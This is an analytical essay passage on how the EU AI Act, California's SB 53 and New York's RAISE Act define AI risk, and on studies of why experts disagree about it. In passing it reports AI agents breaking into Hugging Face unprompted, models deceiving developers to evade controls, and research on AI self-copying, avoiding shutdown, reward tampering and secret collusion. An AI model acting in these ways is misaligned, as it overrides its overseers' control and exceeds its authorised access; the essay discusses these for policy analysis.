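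The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Article 3 only by clarifying what a "safety component" is and adding two definitions of company size, so "risk" and "systemic risk" mean what they did before. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the most consequential practical change postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A biased benefits program is still high-risk under the Act, but the company that makes it has over a year longer to meet the requirements.

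Other amendments concern present harms. The EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also allowed more companies and agencies to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when they need it to detect bias, though this permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Legislators warn in the recitals that biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools can keep certain groups from using public services.

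### "Systemic risk" and the EU code of practice

The AI Act has a separate category, systemic risk, for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A systemic risk has to meet several conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
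- The damage can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model.

Fundamental rights are on the list, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* includes "discriminatory content" among the examples of systemic risk, alongside major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. But the first condition, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, makes it hard to know how much discrimination counts. If a bank trains a small program on its old loan records and the program unfairly rejects 10,000 people, that isn't a systemic risk, because the program is not a general-purpose model. If 200 banks screen applicants with the same leading chatbot, and it has the same bias, the harm spreads at scale. But the chatbot's developer could argue that much weaker models are biased too, so the risk doesn't meet the first condition.

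This ambiguity mattered when the EU commissioned a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The first draft, written by independent experts and published in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation.

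By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list had only four entries: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies could consider if they wished.

Civil-society groups objected that this made protecting fundamental rights optional, although the Act names those rights in its definition. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained to the Commission that narrowing an agreed law through a voluntary code was undemocratic.

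The case for the shorter list is that discrimination usually depends on how people use a model. A developer can test whether its model helps with making a nerve agent, but it may not know that a landlord is using the model to choose tenants. The Act's high-risk list also covers many discriminatory uses. These are reasons to give most of the responsibility to the landlord or whoever sold the landlord the software, but they are weaker reasons for the developer not to test for bias at all, since bias in the model could reappear in thousands of products.

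The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess the four risks on the main list. They must also look for other systemic risks, and consider risks to fundamental rights when they do. Once a company has considered discrimination, it can conclude that this isn't a systemic risk of its model, but it has to assess the risk from biological weapons in every case. Two companies with equally biased models could therefore both follow the code, reach different conclusions about discrimination, and have different duties.

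The argument over the code is a real dispute by Chalmers's elimination test, because the two sides could stop using the word "systemic" and still disagree about whether a developer should have to test a model for discrimination before releasing it.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will contribute materially to a disaster with three features:

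1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
2. The harm comes from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

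Falling share prices don't count as property damage. Developers also don't have to count risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, or from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. But the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is far below the catastrophes that most AI safety researchers worry about. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it.

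A threshold also works differently from an expected loss. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills exactly 50 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 51. The first has an expected loss of 45 deaths and the second about half a death, but only the second can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Courts would have to decide whether a 1% chance is "material". A threshold is useful because a developer can apply it without putting a value on every kind of harm.

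New York's legislators started with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used the term "critical harm". AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now matches California's almost word for word:

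| | New York's first version | California, and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes |
| What the AI does | Helps with a weapon of mass destruction, or acts on its own in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Helps with such a weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or one of four named crimes on its own |

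California made a similar change to its casualty threshold, which was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The lower number makes New York's definition look broader, but the single-incident requirement makes it narrower in another way. Suppose an AI system managed drug doses in 120 hospitals without human supervision and killed one patient in each through what would be gross negligence in a doctor. The first version would arguably have covered this as a critical harm. The present version almost certainly wouldn't, because the patients died in separate incidents and gross negligence is not one of the named crimes.

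They also weakened developers' duties. The first version prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version, and instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

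New York's definition takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can already register through a portal that the state opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

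### What developers have to report

The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which smaller events developers must report to the authorities. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California usually allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours.

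The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to classify under the present definitions. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents physically hurt anyone, so a duty to report such an event would depend mainly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether a regulator thought the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's first version would have been easier to apply. Its "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Agents that break into another company without being asked are a fairly clear example. Someone who cares only about catastrophe could also object to the narrower wording, because near misses are some of the best evidence about how a catastrophe might happen.

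### The British institute and the International AI Safety Report

Governments can also narrow the meaning of AI risk without passing a law. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

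Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of technology, was concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Kyle said the AI Security Institute's work wouldn't change. If he was right, the announcement cut little existing research, but it made new research on bias less likely.

The government's new remit separates crime and national security from unfair treatment. It does not favour catastrophic risk over present harms, since it covers fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, and most of their victims suffer one at a time. An AI safety researcher who worries about models escaping control, with no criminal involved, might also find "security" an odd name for the problem.

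The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by many governments, summarises scientific evidence about general-purpose AI and imposes no duties. The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on weapons and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It covers criminal misuse, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, but no longer has a separate section on bias.

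This scope is still much broader than California's. An unreliable medical chatbot or the loss of clerical jobs can count as an emerging risk even if no one dies. The restriction to general-purpose AI matters more for discrimination, because many of the best-documented cases involve simpler programs.

### Two cases under each definition

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is one of those cases. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families for fraud or overpayment. From 2013 it used a program that gave applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials then investigated the high-scoring families. Under a harsh reading of the law, parents could have to repay a whole year's allowance because of a missing signature. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned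 over the scandal in January 2021.

The program was only partly responsible. It helped the authority decide which families to investigate, but officials and judges applied the harsh rules, and the authority had pursued families before it introduced the program.

For comparison, imagine that a terrorist group gets expert-level help from a frontier model, releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 300 people. Suppose that the group could not have found the same help elsewhere, and that all the definitions were in force when both events happened:

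| Definition | Benefits scandal | Nerve-agent attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: "risk" | Yes | Yes |
| EU: "risk" | Yes | Yes |
| EU: "systemic risk" | No | Yes |
| California and New York: "catastrophic risk" | No | Yes |
| New York's first version: "critical harm" | No | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026: "emerging risks" | No | Yes |

Every definition covers the attack, but only the two general definitions of risk cover the scandal. The others exclude it for reasons other than its size: the authority didn't use a frontier model, the losses didn't come from a single incident, and the program did none of the three things on California's list. If 30,000 families each had to repay an average of $40,000, they would have lost $1.2 billion in total, which is above California's threshold.

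If benefits agencies in twenty countries had all relied on the same advanced general-purpose model, and it had treated foreigners unfairly in each, the EU could plausibly call this a systemic risk. It would still be very hard to describe as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53.

Whether the attack counts under California's definition depends on other details. If the terrorists had killed 120 people in three separate attacks of 40 each, the deaths would meet the state's threshold only if a court treated the attacks as one incident. If the model had only repeated instructions from a public website, California would not count the risk from that information.

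The table concerns risks, but a law can also deal with harm after it occurs. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) call for regulators to separate the two more clearly. They complain that the first International AI Safety Report described a list of harms compiled by their organisation, AIAAIC, as a list of hazards. The EU AI Act makes the distinction in Article 3, which defines "serious incident" as well as "risk". Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to property, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Dutch scandal would probably qualify because it involved discrimination, and the definition sets no minimum number of people affected.

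### Can risk regulation protect rights?

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that regulators make a consequential choice when they treat AI's harms as risks, before they set any threshold. Risk regulation developed to deal with dangers such as pollution, where officials can measure a total and try to reduce it. It works less well for harms that are hard to quantify, such as a loss of dignity. It also tends to assume that people will use the technology, so regulators look for ways to make the technology less harmful and may not ask whether anyone should use it at all.

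Suppose an improved version of the Dutch program cut wrongful investigations from 10,000 families a year to 1,000. A risk manager could fairly report a 90% reduction, but each of the remaining 1,000 families could still ask for an explanation, an appeal and their money back, and the reduction would not resolve their claims. Kaminski also points out that risk regulation often gives the public little say. A parent with a right to sue can act without waiting for a regulator to decide that there are too many wrongful investigations.

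Sociological work on the AI Act raises a different objection. When governments regulated nuclear power, scientists usually estimated the chance of an accident before politicians decided whether to accept it, though the two steps were never perfectly separate. They are much harder to separate when the thing at risk is a right. Courts allow governments to restrict rights when the restriction is proportionate, so an assessor can't establish that a program harms a right without judging which interests matter more.

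The same critics point out that no formula produced the Act's list of high-risk uses, though each entry is plausible. The European Commission can add a use if its risk is at least equivalent to that of uses already listed, but the Act provides no method for deciding whether an unfair exam result is equivalent to an unfair asylum decision. Technical standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, then settle much of the detail.

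They also doubt that the Act can make AI trustworthy in the way its drafters hoped. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished a risk, which someone takes by their own decision, from a danger, which comes from other people's decisions. In his sense, a tax authority that buys a scoring program takes a risk, while the parents it scores face a danger. Whether the parents trust the program makes no difference, because they can't choose another tax authority.

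Risk assessment can still help protect rights, although these objections are strong. An assessor can measure what share of innocent foreigners and what share of innocent citizens a program selects. If the figures are 6% and 1%, a court still has to decide whether the difference is unlawful, but it can decide much better with the figures. Dutch parents had little chance of discovering such a pattern from their own letters. A duty to test the program before using it might have helped them more than a right to sue over something they didn't know about.

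### Narrow laws alongside other laws

A defender of SB 53 can accept most of this and reply that nobody meant the law to protect people from discrimination. A dam safety law doesn't cover equal pay, but engineers who work on dams are still entitled to it. Legislators in California and New York wrote into their frontier AI laws that the duties are "cumulative" with duties under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights.

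SB 53 is one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Since October 2025, state regulations have also specified how California's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated hiring systems. A job applicant can bring a claim under that ban without proving that fifty other people were injured in the same incident.

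Separate laws can also suit their subjects better. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which makes sense for a nerve-agent attack. If they also had to report every suspected case of bias, the office would probably receive far more reports than it could investigate, on a subject that a civil rights agency understands better. Supporters of a narrow "AI safety" make the same argument for a division of labour, but it is more convincing here because the other laws already exist.

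The reply depends on how well those other laws work. The Netherlands had anti-discrimination laws and data-protection rules throughout the benefits scandal. Its data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but only in December 2021, eight years after the scoring program came into use and almost a year after the government resigned.

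## What studies of the disagreement found

Since 2023, several groups have studied why researchers disagree about AI risk. They have had opponents argue for weeks, analyzed podcast interviews, surveyed experts and examined who writes papers with whom.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough study grew out of a forecasting tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with unusually good records of prediction) spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Each group had an incentive to share its best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

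Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, investigated this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the participants as 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group included AI safety researchers and had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

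For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These were some of their median answers:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
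| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work | 88% | 90% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The debate also contributed little to the small convergence in their forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

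The two groups agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to become far better than people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

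The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that temperament might have little to do with this, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while people who expect a break with it need a theory to explain why. That seems plausible, but a long argument about the future can still go wrong at any step.

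Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either side. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had come due, and specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well. Both had underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. These errors are a reason to trust everyone's timelines less, but they aren't evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

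### Looking for evidence that would change people's minds

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The organisation would have to find all three abilities, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 isn't enough on its own.

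Even resolving this crux would do little to narrow the disagreement, as one pair of participants shows. "Yael", a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael would raise it to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% otherwise. "Blake", a sceptic, would stay close to 0.2% either way.

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that METR would find the abilities, and

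(0.315 × 30.5%) + (0.685 × 19.4%) = 22.9%,

which is where Yael started. This isn't a coincidence. People with consistent forecasts can't expect new evidence to move them in one direction on average, because if they did, they should have moved already. Rosenberg and colleagues could expect some convergence only because Blake thought the alarming result less likely, at 15%, and they used a compromise between the two figures. On that basis, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

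Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This might be conformity or a sensible response to evidence that someone trustworthy has found. Either way, people's forecasts depend partly on whom they trust, and the two groups trusted different people.

### Why a longer and wider question narrows the gap

The two groups seem much closer to agreement in the last row of the table. The bad outcomes in that row include extinction, the loss of half the human population because of AI with the wrong goals, and human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its figure for this wider set of outcomes over 1,000 years was only a third higher.

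Both the outcome and the deadline changed between these questions. The question about AI killing more than 60% of people kept the 2100 deadline and changed only the outcome. The concerned group's figure was then 32 times the sceptics', down from 160 times, but the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31. Including disasters that leave many survivors therefore wasn't enough to bring the groups together.

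The longer deadline probably did more. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. Suppose they spread it perfectly evenly. Only 77 of the 1,000 years come before 2100, so the sceptics' chance of a very bad outcome by then would be

30% × 77/1,000 = 2.3%.

Most of the sceptics' 30% depends on including the later centuries in the question, whereas most of the concerned group's 40% does not. The two groups can therefore give similar long-run estimates and still disagree about the nearer term.

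The disagreement between forecasts for 2100 is still factual, for the same reason. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion or its population stays below a million. Everyone forecast the same event without having to decide how bad it would be or whether to call it a "risk", so the disagreement passes Chalmers's elimination test.

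The thousand-year answers show that a sceptic who put AI catastrophe at 0.12% could still be worried about AI. A 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years is not reassuring, and several sceptics said they were worried. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

That remark suggests that at least one sceptic shared the other side's values. We can't tell from the study how common this was, because the organisers mainly asked for probabilities. There were also only 22 participants, chosen because the organisers expected them to disagree about extinction. The group was suited to finding out why forecasts differ, but not to estimating how many researchers hold each view.

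### What podcast guests disagree about

Interviews can reveal disagreements that a forecasting question leaves out, because people explain their views and reasons in their own words. *Why They Disagree* analyses what guests have said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The 2025 version covered existential risk and jobs, and concluded that neither debate involved significant disagreement about moral values. A September 2026 revision extended the analysis to interviews up to March 2026 and added a debate about AI companions.

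Their method has three main steps:

1. Language models summarise what a guest said about AI and break it down into conclusions and premises. A premise can be a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgment or a definition.
2. The models pair each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different person and check whether the conclusions conflict.
3. For pairs that conflict, the models find the premises on which the speakers disagree. They also work out which of these disagreements are basic and which would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

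Two models do each task independently, and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision. These are the main results:

| | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of arguments | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs with conflicting conclusions | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Disagreements about causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Disagreements about forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
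| Disagreements about current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Disagreements about values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

In the debate on existential risk, two-thirds of the basic disagreements are about causes or forecasts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix its problems along the way, while Yampolskiy thinks an extinction would leave nobody to try again.

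Value judgments make up 17% of the premises in these arguments but only 11% of the disagreements, so the speakers often appealed to values that their opponents shared. Some of the disagreements were still about values, so the 2025 conclusion about values was a little too strong. In one pair from the debate on jobs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether a change that is good on average needs urgent action for the sake of the people it hurts.

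In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, the two sides disagree about what makes a relationship valuable, so better data on loneliness wouldn't settle it. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that a machine can replace a human relationship.

In the companion debate, three-quarters of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions didn't conflict. "Chatbots comfort lonely people" and "chatbots make some people neglect their friends" can both be true. This is some evidence that people argue past each other more when they discuss what AI is already doing to its users. But the debate contains only 65 conclusions, and its larger share of disagreements about values and definitions isn't statistically significant.

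Speakers often leave their values unstated, which is a problem for any analysis of what they say. The researchers reply that their models also reconstruct unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the value judgments in the analysis were implicit. This helps, but the models fill the gaps on the assumption that each speaker is coherent. If a guest never explains why unemployment matters, a model may supply a reason anybody would accept, and a real difference in values would disappear from the analysis.

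The human checks covered how the models broke down the arguments, but not how they classified the disagreements. Two doctoral students compared the breakdowns with 30 of the summaries, and in the latest round both accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. The classifications are harder to check, and every percentage in the lower half of the table depends on them.

The researchers also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's project as independent support for their view that differences in values aren't driving the dispute over extinction. The project supports their claim that forecasts matter, but it only weakly supports their claim that values don't, because the participants spent their eight weeks arguing about probabilities.

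### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Putting the same statements to everyone avoids the need to guess at views people left unsaid. The answers fell into two clusters.

People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field found these clusters by grouping answers that went together, so many respondents may fit neither exactly.

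Most of the statements in both clusters are predictions, such as whether we can switch off a misbehaving AI, which doesn't depend on a moral theory. One of the few moral statements was that some present or future AI systems may have welfare we should care about. It had little connection with the other statements, and 57% of the experts agreed with it.

The word "overstated" is harder to interpret. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both. They may think that the danger is real but smaller than newspapers suggest. A headline saying that 43% of experts consider the risk overstated would make that group look opposed to AI safety research, which many of them want.

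Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

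There are reasons to doubt that ignorance explains much of the disagreement. The correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² = 0.053). People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. When Field gave the experts a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the forecasting study remained sceptical after a median of 80 hours of reading and debate.

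The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. At most ten respondents were AI safety researchers. AI ethics wasn't among the occupations they could choose, although some respondents seemed to fit it. One wrote that the most pressing risk today was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

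### What researchers publish, and with whom

Two studies of academic papers do include AI ethics. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers. The 1,770 on AI ethics came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they took the other 1,780 papers from an earlier review and a list of laboratories and individual researchers.

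Besides comparing vocabulary, they sorted the papers by the risks each one addresses. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. AI ethics papers dealt with automated decisions that people can't appeal, software that manages workers, and companies that collect data without consent. AI safety papers dealt with systems that tamper with their own reward signals, secretly cooperate with one another or give false accounts of their reasoning.

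They also found seven areas that researchers in both fields study, including misuse, unreliable tests and weak governance. The two groups can mean quite different things by the same topic. For example, a grant for "transparent AI" could fund an AI ethics researcher who wants rejected loan applicants to learn why a bank refused them, or an AI safety researcher who wants to find out which parts of a neural network make it lie.

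The papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This could mean the fields are converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar. They analysed only titles and abstracts, and one of them assigned all the categories. Their sample also came from two conferences, so it would miss any work on extinction that AI ethics researchers publish in philosophy journals.

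Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who collaborates with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from each field, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

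The rest of their data make the divide look less severe. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had keywords from both fields. But the labels are crude. A paper about a game-playing program that exploits a mistake in its scoring could count as safety research because it mentions "reward hacking", even if its author has never thought about human extinction.

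Roytburg and Miller warn that the links between the safety and ethics communities depend on a few people. Two researchers who have never worked together may be connected through a chain of co-authors, and the best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 53%. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few people write a great many papers, and it has little to do with the disagreement between the fields.

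Their better evidence is that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. The separation is real but moderate. It would be useful to compare it with the separation between two fields with no such dispute, such as computer vision and machine translation.

Neither study of papers measures what researchers believe. Someone who has written ten papers on biased hiring software might think there is a 20% chance of extinction and leave work on that risk to others. Researchers can also write papers together without agreeing, or agree without ever having met.

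### The missing comparison

None of these studies was designed to compare what AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers believe. The forecasting project and the podcast analysis mostly compare people who worry about an AI catastrophe with people who don't. Many AI ethics researchers also doubt that AI will kill everyone, but their reasons may be different, and they often think AI is already doing terrible damage. The findings therefore may not explain why ethics and safety researchers disagree.

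The podcast analysis illustrates the problem because it classifies arguments as optimistic or pessimistic about one topic at a time. An AI ethics researcher who called extinction a fantasy that helps technology companies sell their products would count as an optimist about existential risk, along with people who run those companies.

The forecasting study couldn't have detected a dispute about the meaning of "risk" because its organisers gave everyone the same definition of catastrophe, which is good practice for comparing forecasts. The podcast analysis could have detected such a dispute, and it found few disagreements about definitions in the debate on extinction. But optimists and pessimists about extinction are probably the people least likely to disagree about what "existential risk" means.

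There is good evidence that people who worry about extinction and people who dismiss it expect different futures. It is still unclear whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers are divided mainly by forecasts, values or definitions. Papers by Buolamwini, Yudkowsky and others show that individuals differ in all three ways, but a few outspoken authors are not enough to show how common each difference is.

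### A study that would test it

Researchers could answer the question by surveying both communities directly. They might invite 400 people from each, chosen at random from the authors of AI ethics and AI safety papers, and let them say whether they belong to one community, both or neither. Choosing people by what they publish avoids choosing them for their opinions about extinction. The survey would go like this:

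1. Participants explain what "AI risk" means to them and give three examples, before they have seen anybody else's definition.
2. They estimate how likely certain events are, described without the word "risk". One might be that police in their country will wrongly arrest more than 100 people next year because of face recognition. Another might be that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100. The researchers should vary the outcome and the deadline separately, so that they can tell which of them brings people's answers together.
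3. They divide $100 million between a project to prevent an AI catastrophe and a project to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

The third step would have four versions, assigned at random. Half the participants would read that the money is for "reducing AI risk", and half would read only descriptions of the two projects. Within each half, some would rely on their own forecasts, and the others would have to assume the same probabilities, number of victims and effect per dollar.

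Suppose AI safety researchers give more of the money to preventing catastrophe than AI ethics researchers do, and the difference between their averages comes out like this:

| | Own forecasts | Same forecasts for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The money is for "reducing AI risk" | 50 points | 25 points |
| The instructions don't mention "risk" | 40 points | 15 points |

In this invented result, removing the word "risk" closes 10 points of the gap and giving everyone the same forecasts closes 25. The remaining 15 points probably come from values. The gap would disappear in the bottom row if the dispute were purely verbal, and in the right-hand column if it were purely factual. Real results might be messier, because the word could matter more to people who rely on their own forecasts.

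The researchers should try several probabilities in the versions with shared forecasts, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Different ways of ranking hazards diverge more at some probabilities than at others, so a single figure could make the two communities' values look more or less similar than they are.

The number of participants also matters. If individual answers typically vary by about 30 points, chance alone would move the estimated effect of the word by roughly 4 points with 400 people from each community, which is precise enough to detect a 10-point effect. With 11 people on each side, as in the forecasting study, chance would move it by about 26 points, making the result useless.

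The survey could work without anyone changing their mind, which is an advantage because changing minds is hard. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. If the survey showed where the two communities disagree, a smaller group could then spend eight weeks arguing about those points.

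Some participants wouldn't accept the forecasts they were told to assume. An AI safety researcher who is convinced the chance of extinction is 20% may still have that figure in mind when told to assume 1 in a million. The researchers could ask afterwards what probability people had used, and separately analyse those who had followed the instructions. People might also exaggerate if they expected the results to influence funding.

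Some AI ethics researchers may refuse to divide the money, because they don't think anyone should trade an injustice against a small chance of disaster. The survey should let them refuse and explain why. If many of them refused, an average of everybody else's budgets would leave out one of the most important differences between the communities.

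## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim holds that attention to AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. Many people make this claim even though they would refuse to divide a budget between preventing discrimination and preventing extinction. People who refuse to make that division may still think that others are already making it badly.

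The claim that concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms is about cause and effect. It means, for example, that if fewer people had talked about AI killing everyone, legislators, funders and journalists would have done more about wrongful arrests. Defining "risk" can't settle the dispute, because the claim can be stated without that word. People could accept it even if they think extinction is likely, or deny it even if they think extinction is a fantasy.

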